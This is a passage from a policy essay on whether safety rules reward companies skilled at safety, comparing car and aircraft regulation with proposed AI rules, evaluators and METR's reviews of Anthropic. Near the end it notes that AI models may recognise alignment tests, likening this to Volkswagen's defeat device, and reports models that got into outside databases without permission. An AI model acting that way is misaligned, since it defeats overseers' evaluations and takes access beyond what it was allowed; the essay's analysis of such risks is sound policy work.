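A rule's effect on competition also depends on whether it covers the product itself or how companies make it. Most of the environmental studies concern limits on factory emissions, which don't apply to producers abroad. In their brief, Dechezleprêtre and Sato point out that limits on pollution from a product's use, such as car emissions, apply equally to domestic and foreign makers, and that domestic makers may gain market share if they cope better. A safety test for every AI model on sale in a country would resemble a limit on car emissions, while Amodei's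 wait is more like a limit on factory emissions.

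## Did safety rules change what car and aircraft makers compete on?

Car safety rules, like limits on car emissions, apply to both foreign and domestic makers. Some of these rules set a minimum standard, which keeps the least safe cars off the market but doesn't reward a company for exceeding it. Public scores, such as crash-test ratings, don't ban any cars, but they let buyers compare them. Before the United States had minimum standards or public scores, one carmaker tried to use safety as a selling point.

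### Ford's 1956 campaign

In September 1955, Ford began advertising its 1956 models as cars that would protect people in a crash. All had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly on impact, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and dashboard padding. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety. Chevrolet, a division of General Motors (GM), advertised power and styling instead and pulled ahead that winter. In January 1956, Ford's managers ordered a change of theme, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety.

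Robert McNamara, a vice president at Ford, championed an advertising campaign that promoted the safety of the company's 1956 cars. The Henry Ford's museum page *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* records that many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell". Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline* attributes a similar remark to Henry Ford II, who ran the company: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars."

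Ronan thinks the industry drew the wrong conclusion. Ford's factory sales fell 25.5% in 1956, but the industry's fell 26.6%, and Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. About 45% of buyers ordered the padding and 11% to 14% ordered seat belts, whereas only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Demand for buckles rose so fast that suppliers couldn't keep up. GM, which had opposed belts, started offering them as an option.

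These figures show that the campaign did not wreck Ford's sales. They are weaker evidence that the campaign won many customers, because Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its own. Most buyers still declined the belts. Fitting five belts to every car would have cost Ford about $25 a car. For 1.5 million cars, that would have been $37.5 million, well above Ford's entire advertising budget, and its rivals could have avoided the expense.

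Buyers also had trouble telling a good seat belt from a bad one. When the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed to meet its minimum standards, including belts that carmakers offered as options.

### The safety act of 1966

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. The agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote the first federal standards, and from 1968 new cars needed seat belts and steering columns that collapsed in a crash. The agency copied many of these early standards from existing requirements for cars bought by the government or from recommendations by the Society of Automotive Engineers.

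The minimum standard solved Ford's problem with the $25 cost of belts, because every competitor now had to pay for them too. Under current law, a company that makes no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can ask for a temporary exemption if compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship.

NHTSA has estimated that safety technology in vehicles saved more than 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts. Carmakers introduced some of this technology voluntarily, so the standards don't account for all of those lives. A company whose belts met the standard gained little by making them comfortable, and in the early 1980s only about 14% of drivers wore seat belts.

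### Crash ratings and airbags

NHTSA began publishing crash-test results with 1979 model-year cars. It drove each car into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, compared with 30 in the legally required test. The energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, so the published test involved 36% more energy. A car could therefore meet the legal standard and still do badly in the published test.

The scores were related to drivers' risk of dying in real crashes. In 1994, NHTSA's Charles Kahane studied head-on collisions between cars of similar weight and found that belted drivers were 15% to 25% less likely to die in a car with an acceptable score than in one with a poor score. NHTSA switched to star ratings that year to make the results easier to understand. By the mid-2000s, nearly every new car earned four or five stars, leaving buyers little to compare, so the agency made the tests harder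 for 2011 models.

Airbags took longer because carmakers had a cheaper way to comply. In 1984, the Department of Transportation ordered them to phase in automatic crash protection, starting with 10% of 1987-model cars and reaching all cars by the 1990 model year. The rule allowed either airbags or automatic seat belts, and many companies chose the belts. Some designs had a motorized shoulder strap and a separate lap belt that people had to fasten by hand and often forgot.

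The department had tried to encourage airbags by counting a car with a driver's airbag as one and a half cars during the phase-in. Chrysler's chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had long fought airbags, but the company made them standard for drivers in its American-built cars by 1990 and advertised them. Other carmakers were also fitting them by then. In 1991, Congress removed the cheap alternative by requiring front airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

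The official test affected how companies designed airbags. It used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, so the airbag had to inflate with great force. Between 1990 and 2008, inflating airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. NHTSA relaxed the test in 1997 and later added smaller dummies. The agency credits front airbags with saving about 50,000 lives by 2017. The mandate therefore did far more good than harm, but it best protected people who resembled the dummy.

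### Whether ratings sell cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that insurers fund, runs its own crash tests and gives awards to the best performers. In 2012 it added a "small overlap" test, in which a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, as when a front corner strikes a tree. The impact misses the main energy-absorbing structure at the front of most cars.

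The Subaru Forester did well in IIHS's new small overlap frontal crash test in May 2013, and the Jeep Patriot did badly. Soon afterward, Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, surveyed managers at 275 dealerships for each brand. According to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, dealers reported that sales of the Forester rose by 14% and those of all Subarus by 11%, while sales of the Patriot fell by 2%. This is weak evidence for the institute president's conclusion that "safety sells," because the figures come from dealers' own reports and Subaru had just launched a redesigned Forester.

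Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race*, found a better way to separate the effect of IIHS's Top Safety Pick award from the effect of the car itself. IIHS often changes what a car needs to win, so the same test results can earn the award in one year and miss it in another. Using data on new cars registered in Texas from 2014 to 2019, they compared models with the same test results. The award raised demand for a model by about 11%, which would lift an average model from 0.6% of the market to about 0.67%. Part of the increase probably came from advertising by carmakers and dealers. The study doesn't settle whether awards raise prices, because companies publish their list prices before IIHS announces the winners.

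An 11% gain in sales is a strong incentive. A carmaker that sells 100,000 of a model each year at a profit of $2,000 per car would earn another $22 million, so it could spend nearly $200 per car on winning the award. But much of the gain would disappear if all its rivals won too.

Duong and Scott were mainly interested in a danger to other drivers. Both NHTSA and IIHS compare cars only with others of similar weight, although a heavier car protects its occupants better when it hits a lighter one. Duong and Scott estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds in the other car raises a driver's risk of death by 31%. If ratings gave credit for weight, buyers would get a more accurate picture of their own safety but would choose heavier cars. For every 100 pounds that the average car gained, buyers would add another 7 pounds to their own. The additional deaths from the first round of these increases could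 cost up to $215 million. A score that measures only the customer's safety can therefore encourage companies to sell products that endanger other people.

### The passenger's side

A carmaker that wants an award also has a reason to protect only the parts of the car that the test covers. Suppose strengthening the driver's side costs $50 a car and strengthening both sides costs $100. If the test hits only the driver's side, the model with 111,000 sales wins the same award either way, and strengthening only the driver's side saves about $5.5 million a year.

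IIHS looked for this in 2016 by crashing seven small SUVs on the passenger's side. All seven had earned its top rating, "good", in the driver-side small overlap test. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results. "Intrusion" is how far the crash pushes the structure into the cabin.

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side | What the engineers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Similar on both sides |
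| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Almost identical structure, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion on the passenger's side |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Looked symmetrical, but had much more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off |
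| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Looked symmetrical, but had much more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

The companies had a partial excuse. Every car has a driver but not always a passenger, and IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. The mountings for the steering wheel and pedals also strengthen that side a little. But when IIHS ran its older moderate overlap test, which hits 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, both did well. Carmakers sell many models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side. No one else ran the small overlap test, so a company could ignore the passenger's side in small overlap crashes without losing a rating anywhere.

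The driver-side improvements were still worth having. Thirteen companies had changed the structure of 97 vehicles since 2012, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), drivers of vehicles rated good are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. Duong and Scott's much higher estimate for award winners can't be literally right, because it implies a fall in deaths larger than the original death rate.

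Hyundai promoted its result immediately. In TFLcar's *Hyundai Tucson only compact crossover to pass IIHS passenger small overlap test* (2016), a Hyundai vice president presents the two good ratings as proof of the company's commitment to passengers. IIHS started rating the passenger's side in 2017, and ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. IIHS made the passenger-side result a condition of its highest award in 2018 and of its ordinary award in 2019. Toyota's redesigned 2019 RAV4 earned a good rating on both sides.

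IIHS turned to the back seat next. In 2022, it added a dummy behind the driver to the moderate overlap test, which nearly every car had been passing for years. Only two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating on the updated test.

### Honda's engine and Volkswagen's software

Few people will pay much more for a car because its exhaust does less harm to strangers, so carmakers had little reason to compete on clean exhaust until the law required it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set a performance standard under which carmakers had to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 90% by the 1975 model year. Detroit's large carmakers said they couldn't meet the deadline.

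Honda, a motorcycle company that had made cars only since 1963, could. Its CVCC engine (for "compound vortex controlled combustion") had a small side chamber next to each cylinder. A spark lit a fuel-rich mixture in the chamber, and the flame spread into the cylinder, where it burned a mixture with too much air for a spark plug to light reliably. The extra air let the fuel burn more completely, and the slower, cooler burn produced less nitrogen oxide. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests in late 1972 showed that the engine met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust after it leaves the engine.

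Toyota, Ford, Chrysler and Isuzu bought licenses for the technology. GM reportedly dismissed it as suitable only for small engines, so Honda bought a Chevrolet Impala and converted its V8, which also passed the test. Honda sold about 100,000 cars in the United States in 1975, up from about 40,000 two years earlier. The 1973 oil crisis accounts for part of the increase, since Honda's cars also used little fuel.

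The strict limit helped Honda partly because the company was small and had few engine factories to replace, whereas GM would have had to convert its whole range. This is one of the better examples for the Porter hypothesis, but the advantage didn't last. The EPA and then Congress postponed the full limits, which took away part of Honda's reward for preparing for the deadline and gave the large companies time to develop catalytic converters. Honda eventually adopted them as well.

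Volkswagen faced a similar limit on nitrogen oxides more than thirty years later and cheated. When it pleaded guilty in 2017, the company accepted that its engineers had realized they couldn't design a diesel that would both meet the American standard and attract enough customers. They wrote software that recognized the official test from clues such as the steering wheel staying still while the car's wheels turned. The software switched the emission controls fully on during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal amount.

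Volkswagen's software was an illegal "defeat device", and the company lied to regulators about it. Its customers and their neighbors got almost none of the clean exhaust that it advertised. Toyota broke no law by strengthening one side of the RAV4, and the change did protect drivers.

Regulators relied on the laboratory test for years. In 2014, researchers from West Virginia University published measurements they had taken on ordinary roads with instruments carried in the cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW diesel mostly stayed within the limit, so meeting it was possible, at least in an expensive car. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and it paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion in the United States alone.

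The fraud hurt honest competitors as well as the public. Mazda, for example, had promised Americans a diesel sedan but postponed it in 2014 because it couldn't yet combine legal emissions with the performance it wanted. The same rule applied to both companies, but Volkswagen was selling cars that didn't meet it. The European Union has since added a road test for emissions, which began to apply to new models in 2017.

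### Boeing, Airbus and the cost of training pilots

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. Before an American airline can fly a new model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design and decide how much training pilots need. Both steps are easier for a modified version of an existing plane. The manufacturer can amend the old certificate. The changed parts should meet current standards, but the manufacturer can ask for exceptions where that would be impractical. Pilots who already fly the old version need training only in the differences. The FAA grades this training by level. Level B consists mainly of lessons on a computer, while higher levels can require a simulator.

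Airlines save money when the same pilots can fly two versions of a plane, so Boeing and Airbus have both used similarity as a selling point. Airbus has given its jets nearly identical cockpits since the late 1980s. Similar cockpits can also make flying safer, because pilots who switch between planes have less to remember.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what happened when Boeing made similarity to earlier 737s a condition of the design. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to use up to 15% less fuel. Boeing was leaning toward an entirely new plane until it learned the next spring that American Airlines, which had bought only Boeings for more than a decade, was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. Boeing then decided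 to put new engines on its 737 instead, at an estimated cost of $3 billion, versus $10 billion for a new plane.

The rules treated the two companies' planes differently because one design was older. Most airliners certified since 1982 have a central system that ranks warnings for the pilots, and Airbus planes have an equivalent. The 737, first certified in 1967, did not have one. In a 2012 presentation, Boeing said that the MAX's alerts would not meet the current rule and that complying fully would cost a considerable amount, might cause delays and would require more pilot training. Boeing proposed arguing that the safety benefit did not justify the expense, and the FAA granted an exception.

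Boeing also promised customers that pilots would not need simulator training. Its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines required Boeing to pay $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots could not fly the old and new versions interchangeably. The total would have been nearly $400 million across all the planes Southwest had ordered or might order. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit on each MAX at $12 million to $15 million, so the penalty would have reduced that profit by about 7% to 8%.

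For airlines, the delay caused by simulator training may have mattered more than its cost. In January 2020, Southwest had nearly 10,000 pilots and three MAX simulators. If each simulator ran 20 hours a day and trained two pilots every two hours, Southwest would have needed about five and a half months to train everyone. At the same rate, American Airlines, with 4,200 pilots for its 737s and one simulator, would have needed about seven months.

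This promise influenced the design. Boeing left out a backup system for estimating airspeed partly because it might have led to simulator training. The larger engines made the plane's nose more likely to rise in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, describing MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing didn't tell the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and found the result catastrophic.

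FAA specialists in Seattle objected to Boeing's training plan. In 2015 they listed six systems that might need more than computer lessons, but MCAS wasn't among them. In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the plane, and the specialists learned of the change only after the first crash. In August 2016, the FAA approved Level B training, which it thought pilots could finish in about two hours. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

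Two former heads of the MAX program told the committee that they had wanted the old and new planes to be similar for safety, not to save money. They argued that a pilot might fly the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, so both should handle alike. That is a good reason to make the planes similar, but it doesn't justify leaving pilots unaware of a system that made them different.

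Investigators disagreed about how much the amended certificate mattered. The Secretary of Transportation's special committee reported that experts had consistently said a new certificate would not have produced a safer plane. A Boeing engineer called this "utterly incorrect" because the MAX had avoided many newer safety requirements. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had followed its process, but that the process treated changes too separately and neglected their combined effect on the crew. A new certificate would probably have required the modern alerts, but it might not have exposed the danger of MCAS, because Boeing had told the FAA's training specialists so little about it.

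The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed regulatory capture at the FAA as well as Boeing's management. By January 2020, the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times what it might have owed Southwest. The company was by then recommending simulator training for every MAX pilot. A year later, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the one who stood trial.

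Congress then required modern crew alerts on any airliner certified after December 2022. Two more versions of the MAX missed that deadline, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

### What companies gained by doing better

Crash ratings worked because car buyers wanted protection for themselves and could see which cars offered more of it. Airlines, by contrast, paid for each hour of simulator training, while passengers and crew bore most of the risk of going without it. Boeing therefore won orders by promising that pilots would need less training, although Boeing and the airlines also had a great deal to lose from a crash.

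Even buyers who cared about safety could judge a car's crash protection only by its published score. Carmakers knew which crash IIHS would stage, and several prepared almost entirely for that one until the institute began testing the passenger side. Changing the test rewards broader safety capability, because companies that had tuned their cars to the driver-side test had to pay for a redesign in 2017, while those that had built both sides well in 2014 did not. An unannounced change would make such tuning even riskier, but it would also give honest companies less time to prepare.

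A score does much less to reduce pollution and other harm to strangers. For those harms, a strict minimum standard can reward the most capable company, as it did Honda, but it also gives a company that can't meet it a reason to cheat. Regulators can weaken that incentive by measuring products in ordinary use. They also need to find out for themselves how a product works, which the FAA did not do with MCAS until after the first crash.

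## Which AI rules would reward skill at safety?

A pass-or-fail safety standard rewards companies that are better at safety only by letting them comply at lower cost. A reward that grows with proven safety also gives companies a reason to exceed the minimum.

Suppose, with invented figures, that company A spends s² million dollars to reach and prove a safety level of s, and that company B, which is less skilled, spends 4s² million. A law that requires a level of 10 costs A $100 million and B $400 million. A has a $300 million advantage, but both companies stop at 10. If A later halves its costs, it saves $50 million, but its product is no safer.

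Suppose each point of proven safety is worth $40 million to a company, through faster approval, cheaper insurance or extra sales. Each company then adds points as long as the next one costs less than $40 million.

| Rule | A's safety level | B's safety level | A's gain or loss | B's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 10 | 10 | 10 | −$100 million | −$400 million |
| $40 million per point | 20 | 5 | +$400 million | +$100 million |
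| Both | 20 | 10 | +$400 million | None |

The reward doubles A's safety level, but without a floor, B can stop at half the level that the floor required. That is a bad trade if the least careful developer is the most likely to cause a catastrophe. Combining the reward with the floor keeps B at 10 and still gives A a reason to reach 20.

Real rules would have to create such a reward somehow. The table compares five kinds of rule that could.

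| Design | What a safer company gains | How a company could pass without being safer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose safety practices | A better reputation with recruits, customers and officials | Promise little, in vague terms |
| Approval before release | Earlier sales, if good evidence shortens the review | Prepare the model for the agency's tests, or submit only the best results |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Lower premiums | Satisfy the insurer's checklist and hide bad news |
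| Public ratings | More sales | Prepare only for what the rating covers |
| Licensed private evaluators | A quicker and cheaper assessment | Choose a lenient evaluator |

### California's experience with disclosure

SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks and then holds them to what they wrote. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that companies design their own precautions because they have much of the technical expertise. The companies disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and government bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

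A company takes on more legal risk with every promise it adds. Anthropic, for example, wrote a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin calls the framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally, and says Anthropic was the first company to write one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. If Calvin's description is right, Anthropic kept its enforceable promises narrower than its voluntary ones, even though it has staked its reputation on safety.

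Outsiders also have trouble finding out whether a company keeps its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers, and this helps because employees can see shortcuts that a reader of the framework can't. Even so, a company that follows its framework carefully may get little credit for it. The bill's early opponents deserve some of the blame for its weakness. Lawmakers gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

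A year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues still considered several basic questions open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Until California decides how much detail to require, two companies can both comply with the law while producing frameworks that a customer or recruit could hardly compare. Singer and colleagues also recommend stronger arrangements for evaluating models and say the government needs enough information about serious incidents.

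It is hard to credit SB 53 with making any company's practices safer so far. Most of the leading developers had published safety policies before it, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators and 14-day wait go beyond what it requires. Singer and colleagues report that, during the same year, AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. These incidents don't prove the law failed, since its main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. Its clearest effect has been on the legislatures of New York and Illinois, which adopted similar laws. Its clearest effect on a company may be Anthropic's second document, which changed the company's paperwork more than its safety.

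Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. In March 2026 GovAI, a nonprofit research institute, published a brief by Alan Chan on one of the code's commitments, which is to describe how a model is supposed to behave. In a June report, GovAI studied a possible drawback of European regulation and noted that companies have sometimes released new models late in the EU and Britain, or not at all.

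### Faster approval for better evidence

Approval before release can reward safety with time. Suppose that a new model earns $20 million a day, and that an agency takes 30 days to approve it if the developer submits strong evidence of safety but 90 days if the evidence is weak. These figures are invented, though $20 million a day is modest beside Anthropic's revenue, which works out at about $178 million a day. Strong evidence brings the developer 60 more days of sales, worth

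60 × $20 million = $1.2 billion.

That is nearly 50 times the $25 million that Alexander allowed for a big company's testing. Even a developer that cared only about money would want good evaluators. It would want them early, because a problem found in the last week of training is much harder to fix.

The reward shrinks if customers keep paying for the developer's previous model while they wait. If the old model would have earned $12 million of the $20 million a day anyway, the evidence is worth $480 million. It is worth much less to a small company, since a start-up whose model earns $200,000 a day would gain $12 million from the faster review, less than half the cost of the testing. Rewarding evidence with faster review therefore favors large developers even if the agency treats every applicant alike, unless somebody else pays for small companies' tests.

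This works only if stronger evidence shortens the review. A fixed wait delays a careful company as long as a careless one, and so would Amodei's proposed wait, unless an agency extended it for weak evidence. A shortage of examiners would have the same effect. If an application spends 80 days in a queue and 10 under review, better evidence can save only a few days.

A developer could also get a fast review without having a safer model. If an unsafe model passes a test 20% of the time, a developer that runs the test ten times and submits only the best result has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of submitting a pass. The agency could prevent this by making developers register each test before they run it, as drug companies do with clinical trials. The agency would have more trouble stopping developers from training models on tasks like those in its tests, because ordinary training already covers so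 many tasks.

### When insurers would make developers safer

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so the company saves money by preventing accidents. But no company can pay out more than it owns, and lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer worth $50 billion can cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. This is worth $5 billion a year to society but only $250 million to the developer, which can't lose more than its $50 billion.

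Compulsory insurance narrows the gap. If the developer has to carry $200 billion of cover and the premium matches the risk, the same precaution cuts the premium by $1 billion a year. The developer also gains $250 million from the lower risk to its own stake, so the precaution is now worth $1.25 billion to it. But if the insurer can't tell that the risk has fallen, the premium stays the same and the developer gains only the $250 million.

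Insurance can also make companies less careful, which economists call moral hazard. An uninsured developer would pay for a $40 billion accident itself, so cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.5% would save it an average of $200 million a year. A fully insured developer would save nothing unless its premium fell. Insurance is therefore most useful for disasters too large for the company to pay for, and may do harm for accidents the company could have afforded.

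In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a much wider range of cases. Insurers have sometimes made industries safer by inspecting companies, enforcing safety codes and paying for research. At other times they have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the product's buyers, because market pressure does the least to prevent those.

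Trout recommends a law that would make a few major frontier AI developers buy insurance against catastrophes, which ordinary policies typically exclude. They would buy it from a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. A single insurer has no competitors to undercut, so it has less reason to charge too little. Members of a mutual also pay for one another's disasters, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. The law would ban pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because the risk stays with the company. Trout also thinks insurance works better if victims don't have to prove carelessness, or if the law makes one party responsible for all the damage.

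Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without legislation, and warns against a broad law that requires a little coverage for every kind of risk. Under such a law, an insurer could mostly cover chatbot errors and pay little attention to catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a financial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the article.

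Under this plan, a mutual owned by the leading developers would decide what a newcomer has to pay, and perhaps whether it can operate at all. Gomez's example of the three approved rating firms suggests that such an arrangement can last a long time. The law could deal with this problem by giving every developer the right to join on published terms.

The other problem is that insurers usually learn what to charge from past losses. If five developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, an insurer would see about one every 20 years, too few to tell whether one developer was twice as safe as another. It would have to judge developers by near misses and safety tests, the same uncertain evidence an approval agency would use.

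### Ratings

Public safety ratings help safer products sell, as crash ratings do for cars, but they also tempt companies to prepare only for the published test. For AI, ratings would work best for dangers to the customer, such as leaks of confidential data, and would do much less to prevent harm to other people.

Governments could create the missing demand by buying AI only from developers with high ratings. A developer with $2 billion a year in government contracts would then have a strong reason to keep its rating above the cutoff, but the cutoff would turn the rating into another pass-or-fail rule. Paying more for higher ratings would preserve the incentive to keep improving. A rating also depends on what its publisher can see. The study that scored companies on their White House commitments used public evidence, so a company could have raised its score by publishing more about what it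 already did.

### Evaluators that companies choose for themselves

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments leave much of the detailed work of regulation to private organizations. In their system, the government decides what results it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits. Every AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators, which turns the government's goals into technical requirements and checks that the company meets them. The government checks that each regulator achieves the goals and revokes the licenses of those that don't.

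Competition should lead the private regulators to invent quicker and cheaper ways of checking AI systems. A company that is good at safety would benefit because it could prove its skill for less. Trahan's FRONTIER Act has some of the same features, including independent verification bodies.

The danger is that companies will choose the least demanding regulator. In a hypothetical case where a strict regulator takes 60 days to assess a model, a lenient one takes 20, and each day of delay costs the developer $20 million, choosing the lenient one saves $800 million, probably far more than any difference in fees. Clark and Hadfield anticipated this problem and wrote that private regulators should not compete on how well they achieve public goals. The government's power over licenses is supposed to prevent such competition.

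Much therefore depends on whether private regulators believe they could lose their licenses. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, say that governments must make the threat realistic and have enough expertise of their own to judge the results. If leniency brings a private regulator an extra $30 million a year and its license is worth $100 million, it has a financial reason to be strict only if the yearly chance of losing the license is above 30%. That is high for an offense the government may not notice until something goes wrong. And if there are only three private regulators, closing one could leave a third of the industry without an assessor.

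A government could assign evaluators to companies instead. This would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, but it would weaken the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. As a compromise, companies could choose an evaluator from a list, and a second evaluator they did not choose could repeat a sample of the tests.

The current voluntary arrangements are less independent than Clark and Hadfield's system would be. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.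 These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, though they don't show that its findings are wrong. A new California bill would legally require independent auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). A statute could at least stop a company from dismissing an auditor whose findings it disliked.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, suggests another safeguard. Evaluators would publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists could judge the evaluators too. This would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. It would also let developers copy one another's methods, which they can't easily discuss in private for legal and social reasons.

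### Can anyone measure safety well enough?

All five designs pay for measured safety, which may differ from actual safety. If a reward is worth V, a safe developer has a chance a of getting it, and an unsafe one has a chance b, then being safe is worth

(a − b) × V.

If examiners accept the evidence of 90% of safe developers and 30% of unsafe ones, the $1.2 billion reward for strong evidence makes being safe worth an average of $720 million. If they accept 80% of unsafe developers instead of 30%, being safe is worth only $120 million, because most developers would collect the reward whether or not they were safe.

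Poor measurement also reduces the advantage of the more skilled company. In the example of companies A and B, suppose each can also add g points to its score by preparing for the test, at a cost of g² million dollars, without becoming safer. The cheapest way for A to score 10 is with 5 points of real safety and 5 of preparation, which costs $50 million. The cheapest way for B is with 2 points of real safety and 8 of preparation, which costs $80 million. A's cost advantage falls from $300 million to $30 million, and neither company is as safe as the law intended.

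METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how good the measurements are. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July. But they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

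They agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. A careless developer with an equally limited model might have received the same verdict. An insurer that relied on the verdict would then have offered both developers the same premium.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review, though it removed nothing. METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence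 METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Competition therefore limits how much of the evidence outsiders can check, which is a serious obstacle to Cotra's proposal.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If a law had attached duties to that threshold, the resolution of this disagreement could have determined whether Anthropic faced months of work.

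Capabilities are easier to test than alignment, but even capability tests are falling behind the models. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. That would have required harder tasks, and METR relied partly on other information to judge that the model was not far ahead of the trend. Alignment tests have the further problem that the model may recognize them as tests, which METR raised as a possible weakness in a March review of Anthropic's evidence on sabotage. A model may learn to do this without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize an emissions test.

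Outside reviewers can still catch ordinary mistakes. In May, METR found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey about automated research and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the company's report, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. A rule that rewards good evidence would give companies a reason to run a better survey, even while nobody can measure the risk precisely.

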